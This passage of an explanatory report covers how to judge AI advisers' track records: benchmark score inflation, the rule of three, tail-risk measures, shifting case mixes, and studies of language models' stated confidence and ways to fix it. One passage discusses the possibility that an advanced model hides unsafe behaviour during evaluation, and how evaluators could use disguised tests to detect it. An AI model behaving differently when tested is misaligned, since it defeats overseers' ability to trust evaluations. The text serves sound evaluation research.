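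Prizes make this worse because they reward deliberate gambling. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance of being right on each question.

Public rankings of language models have the same weakness. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much luck inflates the top scores on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly draw a random subset of m tasks from a benchmark of N tasks, rank all the models again, and measure how much better the new winner did on the subset than on the full benchmark. They estimate the inflation by averaging these differences and multiplying by √(m/N), which adjusts for the subset's greater noise.

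The estimated inflation ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, it was 0.9 points, and two of the 173 systems tied for first at 79.2%. That inflation is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Xu and colleagues could not distinguish the two leaders from eleven lower-scoring systems.

A simpler remedy is to choose the winner on one set of cases and then score it on another, so that the choice doesn't inflate the second score. But splitting a record of 784 questions leaves two sets of 392, each too small to detect a gap of 0.01 reliably. The second set can also be used only once. If a developer tries twenty versions on it and publishes the best result, the choice inflates that score too, and readers don't see the other nineteen. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor,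 Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists unlimited runs among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. It recommends that benchmark owners restrict testing on demand, but this restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to check a published score.

### What a record without failures shows

For rare high-stakes cases, the question is often what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an adviser has handled n emergencies and missed none. If its true miss rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − f)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any f that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest rate that survives satisfies

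(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − f) = −3.00

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. This is the **rule of three**. After no failures in n cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when an adviser has no recorded failures. It multiplies the observed failure rate by the success rate, so it gives a margin of zero, as if the adviser could never fail. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applied the rule of three to surgeons' claims of series of operations without a death. Drug companies use the rule too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver trouble, the researchers could have put the rate below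 2.4 per 1,000.

Solving the exact equation for n gives the number of emergencies an adviser has to handle without a miss. If one case in 1,000 is an emergency, a record of ordinary use has to be about 1,000 times as long to include that many.

| Claim about the miss rate | Emergencies without a miss | Unselected cases |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 | about 29,000 |
| below 1% | 299 | about 299,000 |

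Even if ChatGPT Health had passed all four emergency vignettes in its test, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 10% takes 29 emergencies if the system misses none and 46 if it misses one. For a miss rate below 1%, the numbers are 299 and 473.

Good advisers often fail such a test. An adviser that misses 5% of emergencies meets the "below 10%" claim, but has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 emergencies without a miss. A developer who wants such an adviser to pass reliably has to collect far more cases and allow a few misses.

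The upper limit is also easy to misuse. After 29 emergencies without a miss, a hospital might put a 10% miss rate into its cost calculations to be safe. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire, because the limit is the highest plausible rate, not the best estimate. They recommend starting from what is already known about the rate and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation.

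If the hospital starts by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after the 29 cases is 1/31, or about 3%. Another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives 1.7%. With so few cases, the choice of assumption can nearly double the estimate, and the hospital may know little about a new AI system that would help it choose.

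A track record alone cannot show that a failure rate is very low. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites commercial aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure, so the claim that an aircraft meets the target has to rest partly on analysis of its design. Navaie points out that AI safety lacks the well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful.

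### When the more accurate adviser costs more

Suppose two advisers each judge the same 10,000 cases, 10 of which are emergencies. An ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 1,000.

| | Adviser X | Adviser Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Ordinary errors | 95 | 199 |
| Missed emergencies | 5 | 1 |
| Total cost | 5,095 | 1,199 |

X makes half as many errors as Y but does more than four times as much harm, if a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error. Somebody has to judge that figure, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Counting an ordinary error as one unit of harm, X's total is 95 plus five times the harm of a missed emergency, and Y's is 199 plus that harm. The totals are equal when a missed emergency counts as 26 units, so Y is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed heart attack is more than 26 times as bad as an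 ordinary error.

The record supports X's advantage in overall accuracy much more firmly than Y's advantage in emergencies. The one-point gap in accuracy is almost six standard errors, so X is very probably more accurate in general. But the comparison on emergencies rests on ten cases, of which X missed five and Y missed one. If the advisers were equally good at emergencies and the twenty judgements were independent, chance would split six misses at least this unevenly about one time in seven. So 10,000 cases can be enough to establish which adviser is more accurate overall but not which one to use.

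Brier scores can mislead in the same way. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and gives the base rate for the rest, for an average score of 0.125. Another gives the base rate for the rare events but lowers its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It averages about 0.10 and ranks first, since lower is better. Perfect forecasts of the rare events improve the score by only 0.0475 per question, because a forecaster who always says 5% already has a low score on them.

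### Measuring the worst cases directly

Averages can hide rare disasters, a problem banks and insurers have long faced. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, proposes using their risk measures for medical AI. One is **value at risk**, the loss exceeded in only a set share of cases, such as 5%. Another is **conditional value at risk**, the mean loss in those worst cases.

The worst 5% of X's 10,000 cases consist of all 100 of its errors and 400 cases with no loss. The mean loss over these 500 cases is 5,095/500, or 10.2, compared with 2.4 for Y. Value at risk is zero for both advisers because each is right in more than 95% of cases, so it doesn't reflect the missed emergencies at all. The emergencies show more clearly in the mean loss over the worst ten cases, which is 500.5 for X and 100.9 for Y.

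These figures depend on very few cases. If one of Y's ordinary errors had been a missed emergency, its mean loss in the worst 5% would have been 4.4 instead of 2.4. The problem is worse with shorter records. The worst 5% of a 1,000-case record is only 50 cases, and if emergencies occur on average once in 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that the record contains none. The tail measure would then reflect only ordinary errors and would look reassuring for either adviser.

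Deliberately adding emergencies to the test helps if the analyst weights them down to their real frequency. This requires knowing that frequency, and the number of emergencies still limits the precision of the estimate.

Chakraborty illustrates tail measures with a simulated risk model over twelve months. The model's ability to rank patients by risk stays the same, while the mean loss in its worst 5% of cases rises from 0.08 to 0.28 and passes a preset limit by month six. He built the deterioration into the simulation, so the example shows what such monitoring could detect, not how often real systems deteriorate this way.

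### From the record to the next case

All these calculations assume that the next case resembles the recorded ones and that the same adviser will judge it. Several things can make these assumptions false, and a longer record of the same kind does not fix any of those problems.

When a developer replaces the model behind an adviser, the adviser's track record still describes the old model. If 100 questions resolve each month, collecting 784 of them takes nearly eight months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model again. The standard remedy is to run the new version on stored cases whose outcomes are known and compare it with the old one case by case. In forecasting, this works only if the new model hasn't already learned the outcomes.

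Paleka and colleagues show how hard it is to guarantee that a model tested on past events has no information about their outcomes. A 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated knowledge limit of October 2023, gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between the American and Chinese presidents after they told it that its limit was November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. Search engines can also reveal later information. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic. Only questions about events after the model's release are reasonably safe, and using them again means waiting for the outcomes.

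An adviser with a good record on young adults may start to get questions from older people. If the record covers both groups, an analyst can estimate the adviser's overall accuracy on the new mix by weighting its accuracy for each group by that group's new share of cases. Suppose an adviser is right in 98% of cases involving younger people and 80% of those involving older people. If older people's share of cases rises from 10% to 50%, the adviser's expected accuracy falls from 96.2% to 89%, even though the adviser itself hasn't changed.

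Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, and it can't make up for kinds of cases missing from the record, such as a new disease. A record can also be too narrow from the start. Paleka and colleagues note that about half of one set of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, came from a single database of armed conflicts. A high score on that set is weak evidence of skill at forecasting sales.

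Chakraborty proposes to keep measuring calibration, which can catch changes that nobody thought to reweight for, such as the drift hospitals have seen in systems already in use. The analyst must choose how many recent cases to include. A hundred cases can reveal a sudden change quickly but give a noisy estimate, while ten thousand give a precise estimate that may mix old conditions with new ones.

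**Late outcomes.** Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can bias the record. Suppose an adviser forecasts whether each of 100 countries will have a civil war before 2036. By 2026, the only resolved questions are those where a war has broken out. An adviser that said 95% for every country would look excellent. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, just by knowing that they had already resolved.

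The proposed solution is to score only questions that would have been resolved by now whatever the answer. This removes the bias but also excludes most long-range questions, so the record covers forecasts made a few months ahead and provides no evidence about forecasts made ten years ahead.

**Missing outcomes.** A medical chatbot often gets no report of what happened to the people it advised. Suppose it tells 1,000 people to wait until morning, and 600 later report they were fine. The rule of three would put the rate of missed emergencies among people like those 600 below 0.5%. But if the other 400 had all been emergencies, the rate for the whole group would be 40%. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a city's residents is much better evidence of a safe city than no reports from 10%.

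Staff can address this by following up a random sample of the silent cases. If they trace 100 of the 400 and find no emergency, the miss rate among the 400 is probably below 3%, or about 12 people. This lowers the upper limit for the whole group from 40% to about 1.2%. The follow-up works only if staff can trace everyone they pick. Some of the people they can't reach may have died at home, so even a few untraceable people could account for all the misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of any claim of "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

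A track record can mislead when advice changes the outcome. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people that they have an 80% chance of a heart attack within a week, and that is their risk if they do nothing. All of them go to hospital, where treatment prevents three-quarters of the attacks, so only 20 people have one. The chatbot now looks overconfident by 60 points, but a developer who lowered its estimate to 20% would persuade the next 100 people to stay at home.

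The error can also go the other way. A model that predicts death may lead an intensive care unit to treat a patient less aggressively. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct.

One remedy is to record the adviser's advice for a while without showing it to anyone, then compare it with what happens. Another is to show the advice to a randomly chosen half of the users and compare outcomes between the two halves, which also measures whether the advice helps. Both methods mean withholding a warning from someone who might need it. This is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the warnings help, but much harder once the evidence suggests that they do.

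A diagnosis can sometimes be checked whatever the doctors do next. For example, a blood test on arrival can show whether a heart attack was already under way. No such test exists for a forecast of an event that the warning prevented.

**Recognising the test.** Written test cases tend to be tidier than real messages, with every relevant symptom spelled out. An AI system may respond to them differently even without any intention to deceive. It may do better on them because it saw many similar exercises in training.

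Navaie raises the more worrying possibility that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. He supports this with earlier work, not measurements of his own, and he goes too far in suggesting that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Suppose an evaluator thinks an adviser is equally likely to handle emergencies properly everywhere or only in tests. Either kind of adviser would pass 299 test emergencies, so the two possibilities are still equally likely after the pass. The pass rules out only an adviser that fails openly.

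To tell them apart, the evaluator needs cases that the system can't recognise as tests. The evaluator can mix test cases, written to look like ordinary messages, with real ones, or have doctors check a random sample of the adviser's real answers. Hidden tests lose their value if the system learns to spot them, and the evaluator may not notice when that happens. Checking real answers avoids this problem, but few real cases are emergencies. If one in 1,000 is, the doctors would again need about 299,000 cases to show a miss rate below 1%.

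## Controlled tests of language models' stated confidence

A few hundred ordinary questions with known answers are enough for a first check of an adviser's stated confidence, because every answer provides evidence. Showing that an adviser rarely misses an emergency, by contrast, takes a great many emergencies. In a controlled test, researchers ask several language models the same questions, record each model's confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with the share of answers that are right. The result depends partly on how they obtain the confidence.

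### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities for the letters A to D and divide each by their sum. If A has 0.60, B has 0.15 and the others almost nothing, the confidence in A is about 0.60/0.75, or 80%. This method needs no extra queries, but it requires access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Michael and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and got no usable probabilities for its o3 model. The method also fails when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written "therefore the answer is C", it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, whether or not C is right.

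A second method is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how many of the answers agree. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation, and somebody has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 2,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, ten times each. The model was right all ten times on 48.2% of them and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. He reports that this signal separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but he computed it by counting right answers, and a user without the answer key can count only agreement.

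The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess among four options. This takes one query and works with any chatbot. But the number is generated text, so the wording of the request can change it. Models also round their figures, as people do. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

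Token probabilities and stated confidence can give different impressions of the same model. For the three models that allowed a comparison, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and usually a little worse calibrated. Cacioli found that Gemma's token probabilities were better than its stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. A measure of how spread out the probabilities were ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 55% for stated confidence and 50% for chance. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns calibration and the second discrimination.

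### Eleven models, six kinds of question

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses in advance so that they couldn't choose the most striking ones afterwards. They tested 11 models, including six chat models and five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

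The average combines very different results from the six question sets. The table gives means across the 11 models, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is right | 69% | 52% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
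| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |

These rows average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy when weighted by question count. Both averages are lower than the published totals, but the nine-point gap is the same.

The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on reading comprehension. Seven of the eleven models solved between 29% and 45% of the puzzles and stated average confidence of 64% to 90%. But the other four solved at least 95%, and one of them, o3, was underconfident by 15 points. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question to which any model gave an unusable answer.

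The puzzles differ from the reading questions in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the table alone can't show that difficulty causes overconfidence. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty.

### How LifeEval varies difficulty

Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Predicting to within a year is very hard, while a 20-year margin makes the question easy, especially when the person has already reached 80.

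The researchers don't need to wait for anyone to die, because US government life tables give the chance of dying at each age. Let q(i) be the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age, and S(i) the chance of reaching age i at all. A prediction of age k with a margin of r years is right with probability

P = Σ S(i) q(i), summed over ages from k − r to k + r

In an invented example, a woman has reached 90, and the chance of dying is 15% at 90, 17% at 91 and 19% at 92. The prediction that she will die at 91, give or take a year, has a probability of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.19, or about 43%, of being right. A model that stated 43% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on that question, whatever happened to any particular woman.

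On the hardest questions, the models' average stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. With a one-year margin, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, it was 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%.

The reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons of ECE, but they explain little of this gap. On average, the reasoning models' predictions were right 54.2% of the time and the chat models' 52.8%, and the best possible predictions would have been right 56.8% of the time.

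Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, expressed as a slope. A slope of 0 means confidence fell as much as accuracy did on harder questions, and a slope of 1 means it hardly fell at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model from Anthropic, had a slope of 0.996. It stated about 80% confidence on average, almost regardless of the question.

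Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 models tested, check all 8,261 responses, including its own, for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1, 71.0% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.1% from o3, but in almost none from Anthropic's models. On responses with no such signs, the two Claude reasoning models had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3, so memorization can't account for the reasoning models' whole advantage. But Haiku 3 is older and also lacks extended reasoning, so this comparison doesn't establish that reasoning made the difference.

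### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the **hard-easy effect**. LifeEval reproduces it in language models. The effect may be only a statistical artefact, a case of regression to the mean, which Michael and colleagues consider the simplest explanation. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, but judges difficulty so roughly that its confidence varies only half as much as its accuracy. It will state 85% confidence on the easy questions and 65% on the hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its average confidence of 75% matches its average accuracy, even though it is ten points underconfident on the easy questions and ten points overconfident on the hard ones.

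Another artefact can arise when researchers use the models' answers to decide which questions were hard. The questions with the most wrong answers will include some on which the models were unlucky, and this exaggerates overconfidence on "hard" questions. LifeEval avoids the problem because life tables determine both the difficulty and the true probability.

Regression alone doesn't explain why the chat models' average confidence was too high. They stated 66.5% on average on LifeEval, almost 14 points above their accuracy, so they were overconfident overall as well as too insensitive to difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 53.5%, slightly below their accuracy, so they were not overconfident overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that models, like people, also fail to account for relevant facts they are unaware of.

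Whatever its cause, this effect means that any single figure for overconfidence depends heavily on which questions are asked. A developer who tested these 11 models only on science and reading questions would conclude that they were underconfident.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can learn the answers in training. The first author wrote 50 questions of each of four types:

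- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a particular Harry Potter chapter.
- Facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

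Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. The models' scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five were worse (higher) than 0.1875.

This comparison is harsher than it looks. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24, which is also worse than the guesser. A fairer standard for each model is the score it would have earned by always stating its own average accuracy. The last column of the table gives that score, calculated from the published accuracies, for the two leading models, the five below the guessing line, and a human volunteer.

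| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
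| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was still somewhat useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as if they had stated the same confidence on every question. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, because it stated 80% to 100% confidence on many questions it got wrong. Google released it after the 2.5 models, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

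ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score, this rests on a tie. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only before rounding, and both models' scores varied between runs by much more than the difference. The claim has better support elsewhere in the results. Claude's ECE was 0.069 and Gemini's 0.086, and Claude improved on its constant-figure score by 0.079, about twice Gemini's 0.040. Claude's numbers therefore indicated more about which of its answers were wrong, while Gemini made up for this by being wrong less often.

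The benchmark also tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than LifeEval does, because three of its 15 entries are GPT-5 with different settings for how much it reasons. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Some extra reasoning appears to help, since the low setting scored worse than the other two by more than the typical variation between runs. But the high setting brought no further gain, and each setting had only three runs.

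The human comparison comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so that person's near-tie with the best models shows little about people in general. All the questions are in English and multiple choice, whereas people asking a chatbot for advice usually don't give it four options. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the better models stated 25% confidence, as they should, but were right far more often than that. The answer options may contain clues, or the models may have been lucky, as there were only 50 of these questions. The results cover models up to early 2026 and don't show how well later models are calibrated.

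### Why models claim too much

Many researchers suspect that the later stages of training make models overconfident. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If the raters prefer an assured tone, this second stage rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and concluded that instruction tuning harms calibration. Their finding applies to the second stage as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, suggest comparing copies of a model from before and after each step of that stage, which could separate the effect of the ratings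 from that of the other training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes hallucination partly to benchmarks that reward guessing. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If each wrong answer lost a third of a point, guessing would earn −0.2 on average. This explains why developers who pursue high scores end up with models that guess, but not why a model would state 90% confidence in such a guess, since these benchmarks ignore stated confidence.

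Models are also more confident in answers they gave themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its own answer was up to 26% higher than when a user supplied the identical answer. This may have contributed to the poor results on HaluEval, where the prompt from Michael and colleagues presented every answer as the model's own earlier work, although half were deliberately false.

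Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its answer being true. They took questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered wrongly with high confidence, and replaced the answer in the record of the conversation before asking how confident the model was. For example, it had said that the politician Henry Feilden was an architect. Inserting the right answers sharply reduced the model's internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. But plausible wrong answers, such as "priest", reduced it almost as much, and irrelevant ones, such as "board game", slightly more. The model's high confidence was tied to the answer it had produced, whether or not that answer was true. However, the researchers had selected questions on which inserting the right answer reduced confidence. On some other questions it raised confidence, so the experiment doesn't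 show that models never respond to the truth.

They traced this preference to a small part of the network, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference in two models with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Largely the same components were involved on different question sets, which suggests that the models tend to state high numbers in general, rather than misjudging particular subjects.

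A model may contain a good estimate of its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) recorded three models' activations, the values inside the network as it processes a question. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum of these values, to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts. For one model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

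A second probe predicted the number the model would state. Each probe's weights point in a direction in the space of possible activations, and the two directions were nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack a way to express it. Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma. His probes ranked right answers above wrong ones 62% to 84% of the time, compared with 55% for the stated number.

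The two quantities could still be related even if their directions are at right angles, since activations can vary along both at once. To check, Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. A more serious limitation is that their models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

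They also report that asking for a solution and a confidence figure in one prompt turned the directions for accuracy and confidence from weakly aligned to opposed. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But in their combined prompt, the confidence figure comes first, so the model has written no reasoning when it gives that figure. The finding is also hard to extend to reasoning models, which had better-calibrated confidence on LifeEval.

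### Remedies

The easiest remedy exploits models' bias towards their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present a model's answer as something the user wrote, then ask the model how likely that answer is to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers afterwards, using questions with known answers. A common version, **Platt scaling**, replaces a stated confidence s with

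1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses a and b to fit the observed outcomes. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve on half of each question set and tested it on the other half. In four combinations of model and question set, ECE fell from between 0.176 and 0.568 to between 0.008 and 0.036.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, can pull stated probabilities towards 50% but never past it. On a set where Qwen was right about 20% of the time, it reduced ECE only from 0.555 to 0.304, because even 50% confidence was 30 points too high. Platt scaling reduced ECE on the same set to 0.016. As in the GPT-4.1 example, neither correction helps to identify which answers are wrong.

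A developer can instead train the model to state better numbers, with a reward based on a proper score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine a reward of

z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%, so the model gains by being right and also by admitting doubt when it is wrong. Training the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward reduced its average ECE on eight sets of mathematical problems from 0.344 to 0.145. Rewarding right answers alone left it at 0.315.

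The improvement is limited because this kind of training can reinforce only numbers that the model produces. Before training, the three models examined stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. If a model states "20%" once in a thousand attempts, rewarding it for that has almost no effect. After training, Qwen's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

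Wang and colleagues therefore add a preparatory step in which the model learns from examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They choose equal numbers of examples for each target value. With this step before the reward training, ECE on mathematics fell to 0.086, and accuracy rose slightly.

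Cacioli shows that this kind of training can easily fail. He taught Gemma to state confidence based on how many of its ten attempts at a question had been right. His preregistered plan kept only questions on which its most common answer was right, so nearly all the examples had a target close to 95%. The trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. When he later included the questions it had got wrong, its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 77% of the time on new trivia questions. But it almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time.

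Steering changes a model's activations while it states its confidence. Zhao and colleagues measured how inserting the truth changed ten important components, then pushed those components part of the way in the same direction whenever the model gave a confidence figure. For a small Llama model on one set of trivia questions, this reduced ECE from 0.570 to 0.020. Platt scaling did better in all four comparisons, even though the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on the test questions.

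A low ECE was also misleading here. A slightly weaker push gave the Llama model a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The stronger push brought average confidence closer to average accuracy but reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

Miao and Ungar adjust the steering for each question. Their probe estimates the model's chance of being right, and they then apply the steering that should make the model state that estimate. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for one model, from 0.351 to 0.033 for another, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for the third. Each confidence figure is an average over 50 responses, which takes a lot of compute. A developer who already has the probe's estimate could show it to the user without steering the model.

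### Remedies on a new subject

An adviser's developer can rarely collect known answers for every subject that users will ask about. Recalibration is the method most vulnerable to this problem, and the results from Michael and colleagues show why. The larger Llama 3.1 model stated an average confidence of 89.5% on logic puzzles and 90.6% on true-or-false trivia, but was right on 38.4% of the puzzles and 78.6% of the trivia. A correction curve uses only the stated confidence, so one that lowered 90% to 79% would suit the trivia but leave the model about 40 points overconfident on the puzzles. The excellent results for Platt scaling come from fitting and testing each curve on the same kind of question.

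Miao and Ungar computed a steering direction from mathematics problems alone, and it controlled confidence on general exam questions too. Depending on the strength of the push, one model's average confidence on the exam questions fell from 18.7% to 3.6% or rose to 76.2%. But good calibration also requires the right push for each question, and their evidence that the probe can supply it comes from mathematics.

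The ability of Cacioli's retrained model to rank right answers above wrong ones carried over weakly to exam questions from subjects outside its training. It ranked them correctly 62% of the time, up from 54% before training but well below the 77% on trivia.

The benefit of training with a proper score carries over to new subjects better, but only in part. Wang and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on eight other sets, mostly trivia and reading questions. The reward alone reduced ECE from 0.469 to 0.312, a much smaller relative improvement than on mathematics. Adding the preparatory step reduced it to 0.182. The step helped with all five training methods they tried, bringing ECE on the new subjects to between 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.24 to 0.48 without it. On its own, however, the step made the model slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside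 mathematics, and the reward training was needed to reverse that. Even with both, the model's stated confidence on these sets was off by about 18 percentage points on average.

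## Forecasting tournaments as public track records

A forecasting tournament can use questions whose answers aren't yet known, whereas recalibrating an adviser requires known answers. The organisers ask every entrant for the probability of future events, store the replies, and score them once the outcomes are clear, so each entrant builds a track record of predictions made in advance.

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the outcomes in training. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, sees no risk of contamination in this kind of test. Entrants also can't hide their bad forecasts if the organisers choose the questions and publish every score. The drawback is that forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so most tournaments are limited to events a few weeks or months away.

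### How ForecastBench works

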